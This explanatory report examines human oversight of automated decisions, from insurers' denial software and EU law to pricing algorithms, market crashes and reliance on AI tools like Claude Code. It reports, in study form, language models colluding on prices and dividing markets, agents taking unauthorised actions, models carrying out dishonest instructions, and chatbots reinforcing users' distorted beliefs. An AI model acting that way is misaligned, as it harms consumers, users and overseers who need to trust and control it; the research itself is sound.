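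In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that the company had denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. But according to a company declaration that the court hearing the lawsuit has accepted, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals, so people or other software must account for those denials. Appeals of rehabilitation denials also succeeded less often, with insurers reversing 43% of the denials that patients challenged, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

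Insurers say care after a hospital stay warrants close scrutiny because it is expensive, varies greatly in quality, and comes from providers with their own profit motives, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*. Ross and Herman write that nursing homes did spend decades keeping patients for as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care.

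In the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum said that staff use nH Predict as a guide to the help a patient may need, not to decide coverage. The spokesperson also said that the lawsuit has no merit.

No court has settled the question. The judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of good faith. Both rest on UnitedHealthcare's statement in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about the software's purpose, expected savings and staff incentives, but not the source code (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). In August, the two sides were still arguing about whether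 the company had raised one of its defences too late (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Under the timetable Elkins set in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can help keep faulty systems in use. He examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people generally cannot do the job these policies give them. But the policies reassure the public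 that someone is in charge, so agencies can adopt algorithms they could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who was supposed to catch it instead of on those who chose the system.

The claim about people's abilities has good experimental support. Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that laypeople using risk scores could not judge how accurate the scores or their own predictions were. The mammography experiment described earlier suggests that experts, too, often fail to spot wrong advice.

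The evidence that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is weaker. Cigna is a fair example from outside government, because a doctor's signature gave its denials the form that state law required. A former official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that colleagues had wondered whether it fell into "a legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. Insurers under investigation by the Senate also insisted that only human reviewers could issue a final denial. These examples show companies relying on human review as a defence, but not that they would have dropped the software if the rules had not existed. They might instead have automated the denials openly, as Michigan did with its findings of fraud.

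Defenders of human review reply that it works when it is designed well. Their best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-abuse hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike Cigna's doctors, they could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. The trial in which warnings helped doctors reject errors planted in ChatGPT's output also suggests that design matters.

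Neither result refutes Green. The hotline staff caught only some of the errors, and the score's faults came from bad inputs, which may be easier to spot than a flaw in the model. Green also doesn't want to remove people from decisions. He proposes that before an agency asks the public to accept an algorithm with human oversight, it should have to justify using the algorithm and show by testing that its staff can perform the oversight it promises. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who has to prove what, and Green has the better case there because an agency can run such a test cheaply, while the people affected have no way to run it.

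One alternative is to check fewer cases properly. The 100 hours that Cigna's doctors spent on 300,000 signatures was enough time for 600 ten-minute reviews. By choosing those 600 claims at random, the company could have estimated the share of wrong denials to within about four percentage points. Unlike the signatures, the sample could have shown whether the list needed correcting, though it would not have directly helped most of the patients.

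### What the law requires

European data protection law has dealt with this problem the longest. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

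Because of the word "solely", an organisation might escape the rule by having someone sign off on the decision. Under European regulators' guidelines, a token gesture does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The test thus depends on how far the score settles the outcome, even if a person signs off at the end. If naviHealth's reviewers followed its predictions as closely as the lawsuit alleges, by the same reasoning it would be hard to call their decisions human.

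Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules cover much of what a reviewer needs, but neither article sets a minimum time per case or forbids an employer to penalise reviewers for disagreeing with the system. A company could therefore formally comply and still give its reviewers a target like naviHealth's.

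These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

California passed legislation in 2026 on firing decisions made by AI alone. The word "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely" unless a law also specifies what the manager has to do. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025 shows how a law could do this. It would have required employers who relied mainly on software to dismiss someone to have a person review the output and gather other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file. A manager who saw only the software's recommendation could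 not have met that requirement by signing it.

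## Interacting algorithms: markets and prices that no one sets

Someone who reviews one system's decisions can miss a fault that arises from how two systems interact. Each system may follow its owner's instructions correctly, but together they may produce a result that neither owner wanted.

In April 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a book from 1992. Amazon listed two new copies, the cheaper one at $1,730,045.91. Eisen explains in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he watched the prices rise every day until he saw the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

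0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268

which is a rise of about 27%. Starting from $100, the price after n rounds is $100 × 1.268ⁿ.

| Rounds | Price |
|---|---|
| 10 | about $1,080 |
| 20 | about $11,600 |
| 30 | about $125,000 |
| 39 | about $1.07 million |
| 52 | about $23.4 million |

Both rules made some sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order, so its price had to cover buying the book from someone else. If profnath had charged a fixed $100, bordeebook would have charged $127.06 and stayed there. The price grew exponentially only because each program reacted to the other and the product of their multipliers was greater than 1. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17%, the price would have fallen towards zero.

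Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed. The sellers could have stopped the spiral at any time, and a maximum price in either program would have prevented it. The spiral did little harm, since used copies cost as little as $35.54 and anyone could see that the price was absurd. It also took weeks, whereas programs in financial markets can react to each other thousands of times before anyone notices.

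### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with investors already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of two American financial regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

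In a calm market, this is a reasonable way to sell, because high volume usually means plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, soon began doing this. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while buying only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program responded to the rising volume by placing more sell orders (CNNMoney, 2010). Its rule set sales at 900 in a minute with 10,000 trades and at 7,200 in a minute with 80,000.

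The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By then, less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and the E-mini regained its losses over the next 23 minutes. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points at its worst, briefly wiping out about $1 trillion in value.

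People still disagree about the cause. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2010) that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by taking the last available buy orders ahead of slower traders. Regulators drew on their early analysis, so the two accounts are not independent. Eric Hunsader, whose firm Nanex supplies market data, called the fund's program a red herring, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but people also dispute how much his orders contributed. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". His view fits the evidence best, because the crash combined a large seller, a nervous market and fast traders, and might not have happened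 if any one of them had been missing.

Chilton had also asked for "deep breath mechanisms", or brief, standardised trading halts. Exchanges introduced them that June, pausing trade for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 a system called "limit up-limit down" replaced these pauses. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent price, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. A separate rule halts the whole stock market if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, with further halts at 13% and 20%. This rule halted trading on four days in March 2020.

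The pauses have drawbacks. SEC staff counted 1,278 of them in 471 securities on 24 August 2015, and traders struggled to price funds while some of the shares those funds held were not trading. Still, no official could have decided to stop trading in the E-mini in the few seconds that mattered in 2010. A circuit breaker lets people decide in advance when trading should stop, and the pause gives them time to decide what to do next.

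### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A mistake inside the firm caused the loss, unlike the flash crash, though commentators often mention the two together.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. The new code reused an on-off signal that had once activated a program Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. When trading opened, the signal started the old program on that server. The program had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the program,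 which now kept sending orders indefinitely. It made over 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the messages were not designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. As trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up but could not tell where it came from. The account holding the position had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running the old program too.

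The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The company settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings.

Other traders reacted to Knight's orders, and the price moved by over 10% in 37 stocks where Knight made more than half of the trades. But the loss began with one faulty installation, which a second technician could have caught. No such check would have prevented the flash crash, because the fund's program did what its owner told it to do. To find such a fault, someone would have to test how the program behaves when other programs react to it, and its owner doesn't control those programs. Both events happened quickly. Knight had the authority to disconnect its servers throughout, but it lost another $10 million for every minute its staff spent looking for the cause.

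### How pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules. Newer pricing software can learn from results, and economists worry that competing programs might learn to keep prices high without anyone agreeing to it.

Suppose two shops sell similar goods. If both charge a high price, both do well, but either could take customers from the other by charging slightly less, which is why competition normally pushes prices down. Prices can stay high if each shop expects a cut to start a price war that would cost it more than the cut gains. Economists call this tacit collusion when the shops have made no agreement.

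Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at this by themselves. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. In their main simulation, two sellers each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries in each table. After each round, the program updated one entry:

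new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value available next round)

Here α sets how far one result changes the entry, and δ, usually 0.95, sets how much later profit counts. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

The researchers measured the outcome on a scale from competition to monopoly:

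profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across the settings tested, the two programs ended up with a gain of 70% to 90%. In the representative setting, the gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The programs might have set high prices simply because they had learned badly. To check, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. When both had settled on 1.78, for example, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next round. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's overall profit in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not respond to a cut, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. This is convincing evidence that the high prices depended on the threat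 of retaliation.

It is weaker evidence about real shops. At a typical setting the programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a shop would still lose money while its program experimented.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations have to report their prices publicly and pricing software that learns became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly in at least two of four ways within four weeks, such as how often they changed prices and how fast they responded to rivals. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly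 in mid-2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt. Adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by about 15% on average (Clark and Ershov, 2023). Stations without local competitors gained nothing. In places with two or three stations, margins did not rise if only some of them adopted, but rose by almost 40% if all did. For a station with a margin of 10 cents a litre, a rise of that size would add almost 4 cents to the price if costs stayed the same.

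This pattern points to weaker competition, since software that only forecast demand better should also have helped stations with no rivals. Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, much as Calvano and colleagues' programs did. But the researchers had to guess who used the software, and don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If they did, that product could have aligned prices in a different way from separate programs that learn to retaliate. The researchers also stress that they know of no direct evidence that any company broke competition law.

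### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need the hundreds of thousands of practice rounds that make other learning algorithms hard to use in practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy received its firm's costs and sales, both firms' past prices, and a plain-English instruction to maximise long-run profit, but neither was told that its rival was a computer.

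The researchers ran two versions of the instruction 21 times each. One repeated the importance of profit. The other encouraged the model to explore aggressive options and included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, and total profits were close to those of a monopoly. A shopkeeper who asked only for good long-run profits could therefore end up with collusive prices and have no reason to suspect that the wording was the cause.

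To find out why, Fish and colleagues read the notes that each model wrote for its next round. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then returned to earlier points in the simulations and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model set substantially higher prices as a result, so the notes were at least part of the cause. The main finding also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and when the firms used different kinds of pricing agents.

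In another simulation, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models sold several products and divided the market between them without being told to. Both studies used artificial markets with few sellers. Companies are only starting to use such models for pricing, so it isn't yet known whether the same thing happens with real customers. Fish and colleagues list Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the early adopters.

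Competition law mainly prohibits agreements, so it has difficulty with all of these cases. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries a firm can adopt pricing software on its own without breaking competition law, even if prices rise. They suggest that regulators could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that retaliate against price cuts. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, has warned companies that saying "The model did it" does not count as compliance.

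### RealPage and shared pricing software

RealPage sells American landlords software that recommends rents. The Justice Department, several states and many tenants accused it of using confidential data from competing landlords to push rents up. If so, the landlords were all sending information to the same program and receiving its advice, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. They would not have needed programs that learned to retaliate. North Carolina alleged that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the state's largest metropolitan areas.

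A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing but agreed to stop using landlords' confidential data to help competitors set rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The terms the Justice Department announced in November 2025 still let RealPage train its models on confidential data at least 12 months old. They also required the company to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

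In the tenants' class action, a judge gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to settlements in which 41 property companies will pay $359.9 million, according to the Swedish business site Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The companies deny breaking the law, and the court did not decide whether they had. RealPage is not part of these settlements and the case against it continues, Realtid reports, although Multifamily Dive's headline, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), suggests that the case is over. Local authorities have made separate deals, including one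 in which two landlords agreed to pay the District of Columbia $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

Two state laws passed in 2025 address shared pricing software. New York's law prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. California's law applies to all industries and prohibits businesses from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing another business to adopt the algorithm's prices. Neither law clearly covers two sellers whose separate programs learn from public prices, the situation Calvano and colleagues simulated.

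### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, lost money because its forecasts interacted with the decisions of people selling their homes. Through Zillow Offers, which began in 2018, it bought homes, made light repairs and resold them. It had to predict what a home would sell for several months later and base its offer on that prediction. In 2021 it began to use the Zestimate, its automated valuation, as the initial offer for some homes, and it bought far more homes.

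Such a business can overpay even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose many homes are each worth $300,000 and the company's offers are spread evenly from $280,000 to $320,000. If owners know what their homes are worth, they accept only the offers above $300,000, so the company pays $310,000 on average and loses $10,000 a home. Rapidly rising house prices can hide this loss, but if growth slows unexpectedly, the forecasts are also too high.

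In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. On 18 October it stopped signing new purchase contracts, blaming a backlog of repairs. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of the homes it held by $304 million, forecast further losses of $240 million to $265 million on homes it had agreed to buy, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

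Zillow decided to close its home-buying business about two weeks after it paused buying, while Robodebt continued for nearly three years after its faults became a public controversy. Zillow had more reason to act because the losses were its own, appeared in its accounts within months, and were visible to its shareholders. It had also chosen how many homes to buy, so the losses came partly from its ambition to grow and not just from a bad forecast.

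### Similar models acting alike

Zillow was a single firm, but financial authorities worry about many firms relying on the same model or on models trained on similar data. Suppose ten banks each use a model that has a 1% chance of wrongly recommending a large sale on a given day. If the models err independently, the chance that all ten do so on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If all ten banks use the same model and give it the same information, the chance is 1%. A bank that tests only its own model would not detect this risk, because the model is equally accurate in both cases.

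The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for risks to the whole British financial system. In its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, it said that AI could make markets more efficient, but that firms using similar models might take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, making price falls worse. It also considered a more speculative danger, that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely.

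These are warnings about what could happen, and the authorities have limited means of telling how close it is. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the world's largest economies, reported in October 2025 that monitoring of AI in finance was still at an early stage and that authorities lacked data, including on firms' reliance on a few suppliers. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach. It recommended AI-specific stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock that AI had caused or worsened. To test what happens when similar models act alike, regulators would have to include many firms at once and know which of them share a model.

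## Reliance on general-purpose AI: what has been measured

Most of the systems described so far do one job, and an institution decided how to use them. A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude can write software, draft a letter or advise on a divorce, and its users largely decide what to hand over to it. Evidence about how much they hand over comes mainly from company records and a few experiments.

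The available figures measure adoption, which is using a system; reliance, which is acting on its output; or dependence, which is being unable to do without it. A tenant who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint to her landlord has adopted the chatbot. If she sends the draft, she has relied on it, which is sensible if the draft is good. If she can no longer write such a letter herself, she depends on the chatbot. Surveys can measure adoption, but measuring reliance requires a record of what people did with the output. Measuring dependence usually requires taking the system away, as researchers did with endoscopists and Turkish pupils.

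### A software company that doubled its output

Programmers have adopted AI faster than most people. In a 2026 survey cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), over 70% of developers reported using it daily. The researchers also obtained internal records from a medium-sized software company that show what happened to its code.

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

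Some of that rise might have happened without AI, since everyone was under pressure to produce more. He and colleagues therefore compared how each developer's output changed after they adopted the tools with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. The gain was about 12% at first and grew with use. Two other methods put the average gain at roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

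The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. That figure indicates how much of the coding developers had delegated, but how far the company relied on the code depends on how closely people checked it.

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end of the year, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The table applies the reported review rates to these pull request totals.

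| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company began letting software approve some changes automatically. This was an open decision to remove the human reviewer, unlike the case of an insurer's doctor who signs denials without reading them.

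Code quality did not obviously suffer. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of pull requests. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, although the share not merged rose from 9% to 15%. These measures would probably have detected a sudden collapse in quality, but they could miss security flaws or code that is slowly becoming harder to change.

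If quality did hold up, some of the earlier reviewing was probably unnecessary. But reviewing also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, and those who have not read most of the recent changes may depend on AI to make the next ones. The study didn't measure this dependence, because the company never worked without AI again. The company retired Cursor, one of its two main AI tools, in February 2026 and still reached its target two months later, so it did not depend on that product. But its developers still had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

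This company was also unusually well suited to AI. It did not limit spending on the tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were much larger than in old ones. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds of pull request, which suggests that review rates alone understate the decline in scrutiny.

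### How much developers let agents do

Anthropic, which sells Claude, has published figures on how much of the company's own work Claude does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. Both figures measure how much work staff delegated, not how carefully staff checked it or whether they could still do it themselves.

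Data from Claude Code come closer to measuring reliance. Claude Code is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and it can ask permission before it acts. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic suspects that many users approve them by reflex. In August 2026, it changed the default on several plans to "auto mode", which lets the agent work for longer without interruption.

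Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate does not prove inattention, just as the manager's signatures on loan refusals do not. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in removing the approval requests, since business customers using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But if users are approving by reflex, they have little effective control over the commands they formally approve.

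New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains that beginners approve each step, whereas experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong.

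That is plausible, and would mean people can delegate more while still paying attention. But people who reach 750 sessions presumably like the tool, so the difference may partly reflect who keeps using it. The interruptions also reflect only the problems that users noticed. Anthropic reports that the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before its turn ended, so most of this delegation was brief.

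In 2026 some AI agents also took actions that nobody had authorised. This is active rather than gradual loss of control, because the systems themselves overstepped their limits.

### Cheating through a machine

An agent can also cause problems by doing exactly what its user wants. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating earned more money.

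The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that people requested more cheating when they could give a program vague goals or training examples than when they had to write explicit rules. This happened whether they chose to delegate or had to. Suppose a woman earns a dollar for each point she reports on a die that only she can see. To cheat by writing rules, she has to spell out the lie, such as "when the die shows two, report six". If she can instead tell the program to aim for high earnings, or train it on examples of inflated reports, she can get the same money without asking for a lie.

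Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person to carry out. The machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The difference in what people requested was smaller, and they did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Explicitly banning the particular kind of cheating reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

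These experiments measure how delegation changes people's conduct, not how much they rely on AI in daily life. They also show that human agents provide a check that is easy to overlook. Some accountants will refuse to write false accounts, so an employer who wants them may meet less resistance if a machine does the work. The people he deceives then lose a safeguard, even though he has given up no control.

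### Personal decisions in conversations with Claude

People also consult AI about private decisions, which can't be measured by counting pull requests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude's consumer website. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. A conversation can contribute to each of these. Claude might confirm a user's belief that her relatives are spying on her (reality distortion), declare that her partner is a narcissist and she must leave (value judgement distortion), or write the messages she uses to end the relationship (action distortion). The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a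 person values, so they mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have such an effect.

No researcher read the users' conversations. One Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A mild case of action distortion might be a user asking whether to send a message now, while in a severe case the user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

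| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%). Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

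The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, which is closer to measuring reliance. In 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 720, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018%, or about 270, they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

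The study's evidence on dependence is weaker. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe signs of it, such as a user saying she could not get through the day without Claude. Her statement reflects how she felt, or how she chose to describe it, but nobody tested whether she could manage without it.

### How users rated these conversations

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Where users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements against their own values, ratings were below average. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

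People who rate conversations are not typical users, and each rating applies to the whole conversation. The researchers don't know how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. The ratings therefore don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered, but they suggest that a thumbs up is a poor measure of whether the advice was good for the user.

In the same sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic could not identify the cause. People may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As the models improved, users may have had fewer simple failures to report, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the sample.

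The rates are less exact than they look. In more than 95% of test cases, the model's rating was within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the two would count as agreeing if the human chose "moderate" and the model chose "severe". Because severe cases are rare, even a small error rate can greatly inflate their count. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases of severe reality distortion. The screening step erred in the other direction, discarding roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have gone forward. The study is good evidence that such conversations happen and of where they are most common, but it can't give a precise rate for Claude, let alone for other chatbots.

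Anthropic emphasises that users were not passive victims, since they asked Claude what to do, asked it to write their messages and seldom objected to its answers. In its view, users voluntarily ceded their judgement and Claude went along with it. This description fits the transcripts, but Anthropic decides how Claude responds to such requests, and a user in distress is poorly placed to judge how much help is too much.

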